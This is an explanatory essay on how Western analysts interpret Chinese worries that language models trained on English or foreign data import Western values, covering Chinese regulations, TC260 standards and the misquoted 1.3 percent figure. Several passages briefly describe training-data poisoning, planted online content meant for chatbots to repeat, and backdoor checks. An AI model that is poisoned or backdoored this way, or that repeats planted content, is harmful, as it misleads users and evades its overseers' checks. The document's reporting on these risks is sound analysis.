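# How Western analysts of Chinese AI policy interpret Beijing's worries about imported values

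## What is Beijing worried about, and who interprets it for Western readers?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from huge amounts of text, most of it in English. Since 2023, Chinese academics, state researchers, companies and some officials have worried that these models carry Western political and cultural views into China. Imported values are views that a model picks up from foreign training data, from a foreign model it is built on, or from the outputs of foreign models. Most of the discussion is in Chinese, and Western readers usually learn about it through a small group of translators and policy analysts. What these readers learn therefore depends partly on what the group chooses to translate and how it explains the material.

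### The worry in Chinese sources

An early example is *ChatGPT Performance Evaluation on Chinese Language and Risk Measures* (Zhang, Li and Li, 2023), in which three computer scientists at the Beijing Institute of Technology tested ChatGPT on nine Chinese datasets and compared it with two Chinese models, WeLM and ERNIE 3.0 Titan. ChatGPT was about as good as the Chinese models at judging the sentiment of a text, with accuracy above 85 percent, and it beat WeLM at summarizing news and short texts. It did worse than ERNIE at reading comprehension. Its main weakness was answering factual questions from memory, where it often made things up. The paper reproduces an invented CV in which ChatGPT describes a Dr Zhang Huaping, who has the same name as the lead author, as a materials chemist at a different university.

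The political part of the study reached English readers in August 2026 through a New York Times article, *China wants to shape what the World's AI knows*. Pierson and Wang report that ChatGPT mistook Yao Ming, a retired male NBA player, for the first woman from China to play professional basketball in America, and confused *Journey to the West* with *Dream of the Red Chamber*, two classic novels from different centuries. The study's researchers also said that its answers contained much "biased commentary about China", and that it did not dodge or decline political questions about the country.

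These complaints differ in kind, because getting Yao Ming's sex wrong is an error anywhere, while answering a political question is a fault only if the chatbot was supposed to refuse. The researchers warned that their results might soon be out of date, and Pierson and Wang note that OpenAI has updated ChatGPT many times since. So the test is decent evidence of what bothered Chinese researchers in 2023 but weak evidence of how current models behave. The paper's abstract ends with a call for Chinese large models to be "national strategy oriented".

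Later Chinese writers put the point about values more directly. Li, Feng and Huang (2025) write in *Breaking through "data bottleneck" of AI large models*, published in the Bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, that models trained on English corpora "inevitably" fit mainstream Western values better. They warn that such models could be "weaponized" to steer public opinion, and want China to gain control over Chinese-language corpora quickly. Wang and Zhi (2024), two researchers at a state institute for the information industry, write in *推动 AI 高质量数据集建设 促进数据资源开发利用* ("Promote the building of high-quality AI datasets") that training mainly on open English text will make a Chinese model's thinking lean Western.

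The most careful version comes from Alibaba's *Large Language Model's Training Data White Paper* (2024), in which Fu, Wang and colleagues deny that a general shortage of Chinese text holds Chinese models back. They argue that facts are the same in any language, so good machine translation can fill most gaps. The exception is text that expresses "Chinese-style values", which they say translation can't supply because even an accurate translation carries over the values of the source language. They would draw on classical literature and mainstream Chinese media instead. They also blame part of the shortage on China's own internet governance, which they say relies too much on deleting content.

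Official statements are harder to interpret. In August 2025 the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency, published a warning about polluted training data. *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says* (Zou, 2025), a China Daily report, lists the ministry's concerns as false information, fabricated narratives and biased viewpoints. The ministry cited research in which just 0.01 percent false text raised harmful outputs by 11.2 percent. It also described "recursive pollution", where false AI-generated content ends up in the training data of later models. The Vientiane Times (2025) adds that the ministry feared polluted data could mislead public opinion and cause panic. Biased viewpoints could include Western ones, but in these accounts the ministry does not single out foreign text.

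The link to foreign values comes from Zhang Xi, a professor at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications whom Zou quotes further down. Zhang warned that hostile actors could plant content contrary to "core socialist values" in training data, and gave the example of foreign models that had generated separatist content about Tibet. *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Daniel Fu, 2025), an article for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, comes close to attributing this worry to the ministry. It describes a concern about training data from beyond the Great Firewall, China's system of internet blocking, and then presents the ministry's warning as a reflection of that concern. That may be right as a guess about motives, but it goes further than the ministry did in the press reports.

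A technical standard from August 2025 is more explicit about values. It calls for a "correct" viewpoint in high-quality datasets and bars content that violates socialist core values. The part described in another Jamestown Foundation article also does not address where the text comes from. Pierson and Wang cite analysts, not a Party document, for the idea that English-heavy data is a strategic vulnerability for the Communist Party.

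### Where the 1.3 percent comes from

Zhang Xi also told China Daily that Chinese makes up only 1.3 percent of "global large-model datasets". Daniel Fu credits the same claim to Gao Wen, a former dean at Peking University. Both versions are wrong about what the number measures.

The Alibaba researchers give the figure as a share of the world's websites, with 59.8 percent in English and 1.3 percent in Chinese. Wang and Zhi cite the survey firm W3Techs, which found that the Chinese share fell from 4.3 percent in 2013 to 1.3 percent in 2024. In their summary, though, they write that Chinese "corpus" accounts for 1.3 percent among global websites, which is close to the later mistake.

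W3Techs counts websites, so a site with ten pages counts as much as a site with ten million. W3Techs' *Usage of content languages broken down by ranking* gives the base for its percentages as "all the websites whose content language we know". The figure for Chinese also varies over time. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) puts it at 1.1 percent in August 2025, when Zhang Xi was quoting 1.3, and back at 1.3 percent in April 2026. By August 2026, The Next Web's *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (2026) was describing the figure, more accurately, as a share of web content.

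Better figures exist for training data. Wang and Zhi put Chinese at 4.8 percent of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers use. In December 2025, the People's Daily reporter Wang Yunshan wrote in *大模型如何更懂“中国话”* ("How large models can better understand Chinese") that Chinese text now makes up over 60 percent of the training data for most Chinese models, and 80 percent for some. The article gives no source, but even a large error would leave the share far above 1.3 percent.

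Although the number is misquoted, there is a real shortage, because web crawlers can't reach a lot of the Chinese text that exists. Wang and Zhi explain that more than 900 million Chinese internet users moved to mobile apps, whose owners then cut their data off from the open web. A high share of Chinese text has not ended the worry about values either. Wang Yunshan quotes an executive at the AI company iFlytek who fears that long training on English leaves a model with "English-style cognitive logic".

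### Three ways in

Foreign values could reach a Chinese user by three routes, which Chinese sources often run together.

The simplest case is a foreign chatbot that people in China use directly. The Beijing Institute of Technology tested this case, and Zhang Xi's Tibet example also concerns foreign models. Cleaning up Chinese training data would not address it, so the government would have to block the chatbot or offer people something they prefer.

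Another route is foreign text in the training data of Chinese models. In pre-training, a model picks up language and general knowledge from a mass of web pages, books, news and code. Fine-tuning comes afterwards and uses much less data. People write example answers or rank the model's own attempts, and developers use these to shape how it responds. Part of this work is value alignment, which means training a model so that its answers fit a chosen set of values. Most foreign text enters in pre-training, and Li and colleagues say that many Chinese developers have to rely on foreign-language labelled data, open datasets or material scraped from the web. How much of a viewpoint survives fine-tuning has to be tested.

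Finally, a Chinese developer can build on a foreign model. Alibaba's research academy made SeaLLM, a model for Southeast Asian languages, by continuing the pre-training of Llama-2, a model from the American company Meta. Developers can also train on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group told Pierson and Wang that Chinese labs rely on it heavily, in part because they struggle to find enough useful data at home. The answers may be in Chinese, so a developer could import a foreign model's outlook without using any foreign-language text, and a count of languages in the training data would not show it.

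### The rules, and the word anquan

The main Chinese regulation on chatbots is the Interim Measures, which cover generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content, published a draft on April 11, 2023 and the final version that July. According to the expert comments in DigiChina's *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, the draft made providers responsible for whatever their systems produced and required them to ensure that training data was true, accurate, objective and diverse. It also required a security assessment before release. The final version was softer in places. Fu and colleagues point out that the draft had required training data to contain nothing that infringed intellectual property, while the final version requires developers not to infringe other people's rights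 during training.

The Measures also require AI services to uphold core socialist values, the Communist Party's official list of twelve values, which includes prosperity, democracy, patriotism and friendliness. The standard is loose in practice, and Seaton Huang of the Council on Foreign Relations calls it "nebulous" in the DigiChina forum. A provider breaches this requirement if its chatbot gives an answer that contradicts the values, whether the model learned it from an American newspaper or a Chinese web forum.

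TC260, a national standards committee, sets detailed requirements. Its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) lists 31 risks that providers must check for when they register a service. Two of its clauses touch on imported values. One calls for balancing foreign with domestic training data, and the other lets providers use a third-party base model only if it has already been filed with the regulator.

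Most English readers know this standard through a translation by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. The word *anquan* (安全) in the Chinese title can mean either "safety" or "security". The Chinese drafters chose "security" for their own English title, "Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service", but CSET used "safety" in most places. CSET explains in a translator's note that the drafters mainly discuss accidents and unforeseen problems, which English speakers call safety issues, rather than deliberate abuse or sabotage, which they call security issues.

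That is a reasonable choice for a document that covers copyright, discrimination and personal data, and CSET discloses it. But readers who have only the English word can't tell that the Chinese can mean either safety or security, and the difference affects how they understand the worry about values. A model that absorbs a foreign slant by accident sounds like a safety problem for engineers, while a foreign power spreading its ideology through the model sounds like a security problem. Some Chinese authors clearly have security in mind. Zhang Xiaheng (2023), in *Political and Social Dynamics, Risks, and Prevention of ChatGPT*, wants China to deal with ChatGPT's political risks under the "overall national security concept", Xi Jinping's broad security doctrine.

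### The interpreters

Matt Sheehan is a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, and writes analysis for policymakers and others who follow Chinese AI. Carnegie's work on Chinese AI tends to explain rules by the politics and economics around them. For instance, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) divides Chinese AI policy into periods, including a "Go-Go Era" from 2017 to early 2020, and relates each to economic conditions. In his contribution to the 2023 DigiChina forum, Sheehan attributes the draft Measures to timing and doesn't mention foreign values. He argues that the CAC had written its previous rules with deepfakes in mind, and then chatbots took off.

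Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, mostly translates. In *ChinAI Newsletter*, he bets that the people with the most insight into Chinese AI are often Chinese people writing in Chinese. A typical issue, such as *The AI Deflation of China's Tech Giants*, summarises one Chinese article, links to a full translation and recommends further reading. Featuring an article does not mean Ding endorses its author's opinions. He also publishes his own research, including *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023), a study of 26 Chinese models.

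CSET does both kinds of work, so it helps to check which kind is being quoted. Its translations come with a short introduction and footnotes, as in *Initiative to Promote the Construction of High-Quality Industrial Datasets* (2026), a draft of the government's plan for AI training data. Its researchers also publish arguments under their own names. Helen Toner, then its director of strategy, contributed to the DigiChina forum.

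DigiChina, based at Stanford University, translates Chinese technology law and asks outside specialists to comment on it. Toner and Sheehan both appear in its 2023 forum, so agreement between CSET, Carnegie and DigiChina may be less independent than it seems. DigiChina has run similar forums since, including *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*. The contributors often disagree, so usually only the translations can be attributed to DigiChina itself.

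Unlike the other interpreters, Concordia AI isn't a Western observer in the ordinary sense, though it writes in English for foreign readers. The Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a podcast from an ethics organisation separate from the Carnegie Endowment, describes it as an independent organisation based in Beijing that works on AI safety and governance. Kwan Yee Ng, a senior manager at Concordia, told the podcast that influential voices had claimed China didn't care about AI risks, and Concordia's report on AI safety in China argues partly against that claim. Concordia knows the Chinese debate well, but it works under the government whose policies it describes.

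These analysts could read the worry about imported values in at least three ways: as political control, with the Party extending its censorship to a new medium; as a real technical problem, because models do absorb a slant from their training data; or as a constraint on Chinese AI, because text that is both useful and politically acceptable is scarce. The three readings are compatible, but they lead to different predictions about what regulators will check and what Chinese developers will find difficult.

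## Do the analysts read the worry as political control?

Most of the analysts who have explained China's AI rules to Western readers think the rules are chiefly about political control, which is slightly different from seeing the worry about imported values as political control. They mostly describe a Party that wants to keep certain answers from Chinese users, wherever those answers come from. Few of them discuss Western values as such, and Alex Colville, who does so most directly, concedes that the worry has some truth in it.

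### Sheehan on where the rules came from

Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, calls information control "a central goal" of China's first three major AI regulations: the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms, the 2022 rules on "deep synthesis" (media that AI generates or alters) and the 2023 draft on generative AI. The motive he ranks first is making the technology serve the Party's agenda, especially control of information and the political stability that follows from it. The second is addressing AI's social and economic effects on Chinese people, and the third is leading the world in AI.

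*Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) gives the history behind this ranking, following key terms in the first two regulations back to their early appearances in state media. "Algorithmic recommendation" leads back to Toutiao, an app from ByteDance, which later created TikTok. Toutiao chose stories for each reader by algorithm, and by 2016 it was China's most popular news app. That December ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told a business magazine that the company shouldn't try to instil values in its users and didn't need an editor-in-chief. The People's Daily replied the same month that an age of algorithms needed editors-in-chief even more. In 2018 the CAC made app stores block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks, and Zhang apologised.

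Sheehan's explanation is that the Party had always been able to hold a person responsible for featuring a story, but Toutiao let an algorithm decide. Foreign influence plays no part in this. Toutiao was a Chinese company serving Chinese readers, and the Party objected because the feed followed the readers' interests instead of the Party's. If chatbots bother Beijing for the same reason, a model trained entirely on Chinese text would bother it too.

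The deep synthesis rules also had a domestic trigger. In February 2019 an internet user swapped one Chinese actress's face for another's in a clip from a 1990s television series, and the video went viral. Sheehan found that almost every early state media article about deepfakes cited American research. Chinese regulators and scholars were evidently willing to borrow foreign ideas about governing AI, but that does not mean they would accept a foreign model's answers about Taiwan.

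### The policy funnel

Sheehan doesn't think Xi Jinping simply dictates these rules. He describes a "policy funnel" with four layers. Real-world events, such as the release of ChatGPT, create a need for policy. Xi's priorities and Party ideology then determine what counts as a problem. In the "world of ideas", academics, think tanks, journalists and companies argue about what to do. Finally, Party and state agencies write the rules. Ideas can move back and forth between the layers, and Sheehan thinks most of the activity on AI has taken place in the last two.

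He gives several kinds of evidence for this. State media didn't describe Xi as directing the AI regulations, as they often do in other areas. The CAC had limited technical and legal expertise, so it relied on outsiders. A single regulation may involve more than a hundred experts, some of whom draft parts of it. Outsiders also influenced what the rules covered and the terms they used. After a 2020 magazine exposé about food delivery workers caused a public outcry, the recommendation rules gained protections for workers scheduled by algorithms. The technology company Tencent popularised "deep synthesis" as a milder term than "deepfakes", and the CAC adopted it.

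This matters for imported values because much of the evidence comes from the world of ideas. The computer scientists who tested ChatGPT, the researchers at the state institute and the Alibaba team all work outside the agencies that write the rules, so their arguments may or may not reach a regulation. Their motives are also hard to judge from the texts. Sheehan notes that few people in this layer will go against the Party's ideology, so a researcher who wants money for Chinese datasets has a reason to mention Western values whether or not they are the main concern. Tracing the worry from academic journals into the rules might settle this, but Sheehan's two papers trace other ideas.

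In an interview with Colville, *How China Thinks About AI Safety* (Colville 2024), Sheehan said that until mid-2023 AI regulation was "a public opinion management issue" that the leadership could leave to the CAC. When the Party talked about AI "safety", it mostly meant ideological security, political stability and control of content. The leadership then began to see AI as a matter of national power, and other agencies resisted the CAC's strictest demands. This helps explain why the final Interim Measures were softer than the draft.

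People Sheehan spoke to at a Shanghai conference in July 2024 described the CAC as a very hands-on regulator that was constantly testing models and changing what counted as unacceptable content, sometimes daily. These checks apply to a model's outputs rather than the sources it learned from.

### What the forum and CSET say the rules are for

The contributors to DigiChina's April 2023 forum mostly saw the draft Measures as an extension of censorship. Paul Triolo, then at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, explained in the most detail how censorship would have to change. Chinese censors had blocked websites and searched for forbidden words for more than two decades, but a chatbot writes a new answer to every question, so a list of keywords no longer works. Triolo expected regulators to push companies towards "political alignment" instead, which would mean choosing their data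 carefully, using human feedback to steer the model and adding guardrails around sensitive topics. He doubted that the CAC had the technical skill to supervise this.

Seaton Huang and Rogier Creemers put more weight on continuity. Huang saw no departure from existing content policy. Creemers, a specialist in Chinese technology law at Leiden University, pointed out that the CAC had issued very similar rules for all kinds of online content since 2014, with the same lists of banned material and the same liability for large providers. Creemers also expected Chinese companies to put generative AI into cars and household goods, where people rarely ask for political opinions.

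Huang comes close to the question of imported values when he suggests that companies might comply by training on "pre-firewalled information", which presumably means text that China's internet censorship has already filtered. That would remove a lot of foreign material, but Huang presents it as a way to avoid forbidden answers and doesn't say that the foreign material is itself the problem.

Yan Luo and Xuezi Dan, lawyers at Covington & Burling, were less inclined to see the draft as peculiarly Chinese. They listed data protection, discrimination, bias and the quality of training data as issues that governments debate everywhere, and thought content moderation, security assessments and algorithmic transparency were of particular concern to Beijing. Because they included bias among the shared issues, their reading allows for an ordinary technical worry about slanted data. But neither they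 nor the other contributors say whether a Western slant would count. Helen Toner, for instance, wrote about how much data companies would be able to use.

CSET is blunter, writing in a December 2025 summary of its translations that China's standards for generative AI reflect the leadership's concern about output "that the Communist Party finds objectionable". This category is broad, and CSET's description of one draft standard lists pornography, bullying, hate speech and copyright infringement alongside criticism of the Party's monopoly on power. CSET also notes that some of the risks in the standards, including algorithmic bias and the disclosure of personal information, are widely recognised abroad, while the guidance on questions about the country's political system and history is specific to China's censored internet.

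The summary doesn't mention imported values, although CSET translated the clause on balancing foreign and domestic training data. The addition it highlights is a security check on the supply chain for a model's hardware and software. A reader who relied on the summary would learn that Beijing wants to control what chatbots say, but not that the standard covers foreign text.

### How much harm can one answer do?

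If the worry is about control, its seriousness depends on how much damage a chatbot can do to the Party. In their 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Scott Singer and Sheehan suggest that the damage may be less than officials first feared, because a chatbot answers one person at a time while a social media post can reach millions. If a chatbot gives a forbidden view of Tiananmen or Taiwan, one user sees it, which doesn't endanger the Party's hold on public opinion as a viral post might. They offer this as a possible reason why regulation had eased slightly over the previous two years.

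They also think officials have become more confident about controlling models. Companies filed 238 generative AI services with the CAC in 2024, up from 64 in 2023. Some of that growth must reflect the larger number of Chinese companies building chatbots, but a regulator alarmed by the technology would probably not have let so many through.

The one-user argument works well for slips but less well for imported values, because a slant from training data isn't random. If a model has absorbed a Western view of human rights, it will tend to give that view to everyone who asks, and a popular chatbot may have many millions of users. No single answer goes viral, but the combined effect could be closer to broadcasting than Singer and Sheehan's comparison implies. They were writing about forbidden answers in general and don't consider this case. Their argument is also an inference from how regulators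 behave, and the CAC's constant testing suggests the agency still takes individual answers seriously.

### Colville and Thibaut on exported values

Colville covered Chinese AI for the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, before moving to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI). In a July 2025 article for the group, Colville criticised Sheehan and Singer for seeing growing agreement between China and the West on AI safety, and argued that "China's first priority is control for political ends". Sheehan had already told Colville that the Party's idea of AI safety used to be mostly ideological, so their disagreement is about how far the Party has since added concern about catastrophic accidents.

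Colville's main evidence is a set of sample test questions published to accompany the TC260 standard. *Guided Intelligence*, a report by Colville, Yang and colleagues that Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency funded, reproduces some of them. One is whether foreign media reports about China are often inaccurate or one-sided. Another is when the concept of human rights can be justified as a tool to destabilise a country. These questions are better evidence of a concern with foreign values than anything in the DigiChina forum, because they mention foreign media and present human rights as a possible threat. They are only samples, though, and companies have their own tests. They also show which subjects regulators consider risky, but not what a good answer would be.

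Sheehan's history of the worry starts with a Chinese news app, while the one in *Guided Intelligence* starts with Xi's 2013 speech on propaganda, which described a "public opinion struggle" with the West. Colville and colleagues write that Xi sees talk of "universal values", such as human rights, as a pretext for overthrowing the Party. On this account, the fear of Western values is older than chatbots, and AI gives the Party a chance to respond. They cite a journalism professor at Fudan University who argued in December 2024 that generative AI could offer foreign audiences an alternative to "Western-centrism".

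Both histories can be right. Sheehan explains why the CAC began regulating algorithms, and Colville and colleagues explain why the leadership sees Western ideas in particular as dangerous. But Colville sometimes makes claims without giving evidence. In the first issue of ASPI's *AI Under Heaven*, a newsletter launched in July 2026, Colville writes that "unsafe behaviour" in Chinese regulations can include support for Western values such as independent journalism. That may well be true in practice, but the newsletter cites no case of a regulator applying the term that way.

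Colville and Kenton Thibaut, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council in Washington, also worry about China exporting its own values. Pierson and Wang report that the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has released WanJuan, a large dataset designed to align with "mainstream Chinese values" and available in languages including Arabic, Russian and Thai. Colville told them that such exports give authoritarian states more power to dictate a chatbot's values. Thibaut said that cheap models and free data would tie developing countries to Chinese technology, and that "the overarching goal is to make the world safer for the party".

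Thibaut's own research gives a more cautious account of how coordinated this is. *AI cooperation under the shadow of China's Digital Silk Road* (2026), published by the Atlantic Council's DFRLab, describes China's overseas technology programme as a flexible framework in which the central government sets broad priorities and companies sometimes relabel existing commercial projects to fit them. This resembles Sheehan's funnel. A Chinese dataset on a foreign website therefore isn't necessarily part of a propaganda plan, though WanJuan's stated aim makes it a stronger example than most.

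In the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, Yaqiu Wang similarly describes information control as a core design requirement of Chinese AI. Wang cites the China Media Project for this point, so the article adds little independent support.

### Does a political motive make the worry false?

Some of these analysts suspect bad faith. In March 2026 the state news agency Xinhua reported on people who plant material online so that chatbots will repeat it, and asked who guards the truth in China's chatbot era. The China Media Project (2026) called the question "disingenuous" because the Party has never given up its claim to decide what is true. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't show that planted material is harmless or that officials aren't really worried about it.

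Likewise, the Party's motives for worrying about imported values don't affect whether a model trained mostly on English text leans towards Western views. *Guided Intelligence* itself quotes Singapore's digital minister, who said that Western models trained mainly on English may not meet the needs of Singapore and its neighbours, and Singapore has no interest in protecting the Chinese Communist Party. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, a 2026 study in Nature, found that government control of the media already affects models' answers through their training data, so training data can shape the views a model expresses.

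If anything, China's data exports suggest that the worry is sincere. Building a dataset around "mainstream Chinese values" and offering it to foreign developers would make little sense unless its makers believed that training data shapes what a model says. *WeChat's OpenClaw Scales the Great Firewall*, another issue of Colville's newsletter, describes a Chinese lecturer's proposal to use algorithms and datasets to spread the Party's messages abroad, in the name of "de-biasing" foreign models. The lecturer presumably thinks that foreign models are biased and that data can change them. But the exports do undermine any claim that China's aim is neutrality.

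The timing also counts against the idea that the worry is merely an excuse for control. Singer and Sheehan argue that Beijing tightens its grip when it feels technologically strong and relaxes it when it feels behind. They say China was trying to catch up from late 2022 to early 2025. The Beijing Institute of Technology study and the state institute's paper both date from these years. Two papers aren't conclusive, but they suggest that some Chinese researchers were worried about foreign bias even while regulators were loosening the rules.

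Colville most clearly separates the truth of Beijing's worry from the motive behind it in *_China_Chatbot_15*, a newsletter issue from early 2025. Colville writes that most of the internet is Western content and that this is "a problematic bias in itself", but objects to the remedy. In a 2024 paper, the Chinese company DeepSeek said it had filtered out contentious content, including "values influenced by regional cultures", to avoid bias in its V2 model. Its only example came from American culture. Colville thinks the developers were almost certainly treating human rights as one of these regional values, but this is a guess, because the passage Colville quotes doesn't mention human rights. Either way, removing American views does not make a dataset neutral if censors have already vetted the Chinese text left in it.

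## Do they treat value bias in training data as a real technical problem?

Western analysts mostly don't treat value bias in training data as a real technical problem, and the Chinese rules they translate give them little reason to. If Chinese regulators saw imported values as an engineering fault, their technical standards would presumably include a way for companies to measure it. TC260's standard, which CSET has translated in several versions, comes closest, but its provisions on foreign material grew weaker between 2023 and 2025.

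### The foreign-data clause in three versions

TC260 published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* in October 2023. A revised version followed in February 2024, a draft national standard in May 2024 and the final national standard in April 2025. The table leaves out the May draft.

| | October 2023 | February 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
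| Foreign data | Companies must "reasonably match" domestic and foreign sources | The same, but only "if it is necessary" to use foreign data | The same condition |
| Information that China blocks | No use in training | No use in training | No separate clause |
| Base models not filed with the regulator | No use in research and development | No use in services built on another company's model | No ban |
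| What the 5 percent test counts | 20 types of content from an earlier internet regulation | Mainly 29 of the 31 listed risks | Mainly 29 of the 31 listed risks |

In its introduction to the 2023 translation, CSET wrote that the draft required companies to add more foreign-language content. The clause doesn't clearly support that reading, since it sets no ratio and doesn't specify whether companies need more foreign or domestic content. A company with too much English text could comply by adding Chinese text. The clause also classifies content by where it comes from, not by language. CSET explains in a later footnote that the Chinese word for "foreign" here means anything from outside mainland China, including Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. A Chinese-language newspaper from Taiwan therefore counts as foreign, while the English-language China Daily counts as domestic.

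CSET's reading has some support, because the same clause asks for more diverse data and for several sources in each language, with English as an example. But CSET left this reading out of its introduction to the February 2024 translation, and the 2025 text rules it out. In that text's appendix on checking compliance, TC260 accepts either a reasonable proportion of domestic and foreign data or no foreign data at all.

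The words "if it is necessary" are probably routine wording rather than a hint to avoid foreign text. TC260 uses the same phrase in a note about content that companies reach through web links, where it means "in cases where". The most likely effect of the change is that a company without foreign data doesn't have to find some.

The ban on blocked information targeted foreign politics more directly. The 2023 draft cites Article 50 of China's Cybersecurity Law, which lets the authorities block prohibited information from abroad. The 2025 standard omits the ban, but companies must still filter illegal content out of all their training data, so the practical difference may be small.

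The rule on base models changed the most. The 2023 draft barred Chinese companies from even doing research and development on a model that nobody had filed with the regulator, which would have excluded Meta's Llama unless someone filed it. By 2024 the rule covered only services built on another company's model. The 2025 standard only recommends telling users which base model a service runs on, and assessors may skip that item. It does require companies to check their models for backdoors, but a backdoor is a hidden trigger that someone has planted, so the check would not detect a general outlook absorbed from training data.

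A companion draft, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, deals with distillation, or training on another model's answers. It tells companies to record which model produced any AI-generated text they use for fine-tuning. An inspector could use those records to see how much a Chinese chatbot had learned from an American one. But the draft applies the same rule to Chinese and foreign models, and its requirements for collecting and using data contain no clause on foreign sources. CSET's introduction to the translation describes part of the draft as censorship of criticism of the Party and does not mention foreign bias.

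### What the 5 percent test can find

Companies must sample each data source at random and reject it if more than 5 percent of the sampled items contain "illegal and unhealthy" information.

Suppose the company samples 1,000 documents from an English-language news site. If its reviewers flag 60 of them (6 percent), the company can't use the site. If they flag 40 (4 percent), it can, but it still has to filter out the flagged documents before training. In the February 2024 and April 2025 versions, the company runs the test twice, before and after it collects the data.

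TC260 sets no sample size for this test, and chance affects the result even with 1,000 documents. If exactly 5 percent of a site's documents deserved a flag, a sample that size would contain 50 of them on average, but about one sample in six would contain at most 40 or at least 60. The result also depends on how a company divides up its data, because a "source" can be a single domain name or a whole open-source dataset. A political magazine that would fail if tested alone could pass as a small part of a large web archive.

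Whether the test can detect imported values depends on what reviewers flag. The 31 risks in the standard's Appendix A fall into five groups:

- eight concern core socialist values;
- nine concern discrimination;
- five are commercial violations, such as copyright infringement;
- seven concern other people's rights, such as privacy;
- two concern accuracy and usefulness in sensitive services such as medicine, and the 5 percent test leaves these out.

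The eight core-values risks are subversion, harm to national security or the national image, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography, harmful falsehoods, and anything else the law prohibits. None of them mentions Western or foreign values. A reviewer would probably flag an article calling for Taiwanese independence. But an advice column that assumes adults should choose a career without consulting their parents breaks no rule on the list, and neither does a film review that praises a hero for defying authority. A reviewer would find no violations in a thousand such documents, even though a model trained on millions of them might well absorb their outlook.

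TC260's test can find listed content but probably not diffuse cultural values. This is an inference from the wording, since TC260 doesn't discuss the question. A strict reviewer could interpret some categories very broadly, such as "harm to the national image", but would still be judging one document at a time, whereas a cultural slant comes from the whole mix of documents. Only the foreign-data clause deals with that mix, and it doesn't define "reasonable".

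Tests of a model's answers are more promising. Companies need a bank of at least 2,000 questions, including at least 50 for each of the eight core-values risks. At least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. Companies also need at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, beliefs, culture and history. The model may refuse no more than 5 percent of these, so a company can't hide a slant by making its chatbot refuse everything. An imported view of China's political system could show up in these tests, but an imported view of marriage or ambition probably wouldn't.

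### What Ding and Concordia mean by values

Ding often writes about "value alignment", which AI researchers generally use to mean making a model do what people want and approve of, whoever those people are. The phrase has a narrower meaning in discussions of Beijing's worry about Western text in training data.

Ding's *Tencent Res. Institute Tackles Value Alignment* (2024) covers a Tencent report that discusses value alignment alongside the security and ethics of large models. According to ChinAI's *Tencent Research Institute releases Large Model Security & Ethics Report* (2024), university groups and the team behind Tencent's Hunyuan model helped write the report. The engineers' involvement is some evidence that Chinese companies see alignment as technical work, but not that they were trying to remove Western values.

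The wider meaning is clearer in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, wrote it with contributors from the industry and public security ministries, among others. The report lists "value alignment lapses" among the unknown risks of fast-growing capabilities. The worry is that models will become too capable to control, which could also happen with a model trained entirely on Chinese text.

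Ding is struck by how closely the report follows foreign work. It cites a German research centre on ways to trick chatbots, an international list of software vulnerabilities and Stanford University's annual AI Index. Chinese officials who worried about Western ideas in training data were evidently happy to use Western ideas about AI safety. Sheehan found much the same in the history of the deepfake rules.

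Ding came closer to the language question in June 2024, when he linked to a Chinese article called "What is the 'mother tongue' of LLMs?" in "Around the Horn", a regular feature that lists several Chinese articles and lets readers vote on which one he should cover. The link shows that he thought the topic might interest readers, but not what he thinks of it.

Ding's research with Jenny Xiao better shows what Chinese developers wrote about before the worry spread. Ding and Xiao found that the papers or announcements for 12 of the 26 models they studied discussed ethics or governance, mainly bias, misuse and environmental harm. One group of developers warned that models learn human prejudices from their data, so the basic idea of value bias was familiar. But the example Ding and Xiao give is of domestic bias. When researchers prompted Yuan 1.0, a model from the Chinese company Inspur, with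 opinions about traditional patriarchy, it generated the claim that "female fertility is the basis of social status".

Their section on technological nationalism discusses foreign influence mainly as anxiety about American chips and access to American models. An expert at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence said the academy had a duty to release language models "under China's discourse leadership", which hints at a concern with values. The academy's own dataset held 2.3 terabytes of Chinese text and 0.3 of English, or about 88 percent Chinese. All 26 models date from 2020 to 2022, mostly before ChatGPT, which may explain why their papers don't mention imported values.

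Concordia has had more opportunity to discuss the subject, having published its first *State of AI Safety in China* report in October 2023. But it chose to focus on "frontier AI risks", meaning dangers from the most capable models, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control. That leaves little room to discuss what chatbots say about human rights.

Its newsletter, AI Safety in China, follows the same priorities. One issue reports three Chinese surveys of research on alignment and evaluation, and another covers new papers on value alignment alongside work on the safety of AI agents. The headline items in a later issue include a Politburo meeting on AI, a scholar's case for treating existential risk as a national security matter, and Alibaba's alignment and content-screening measures. These issues present content control as something companies do and value alignment as a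 field of research, and they don't present either as a reason to worry about English text.

Concordia writes about catastrophic risks, which have little to do with the political slant of training data, so its work is not evidence that it thinks the worry is baseless.

### What the experiments show

*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, by Hannah Waight, Eddie Yang and colleagues, shows in detail how training data can shape the political slant of a model's answers. But it studies the influence of Chinese state media on models, including American ones, rather than the foreign influence on Chinese models that worries Beijing.

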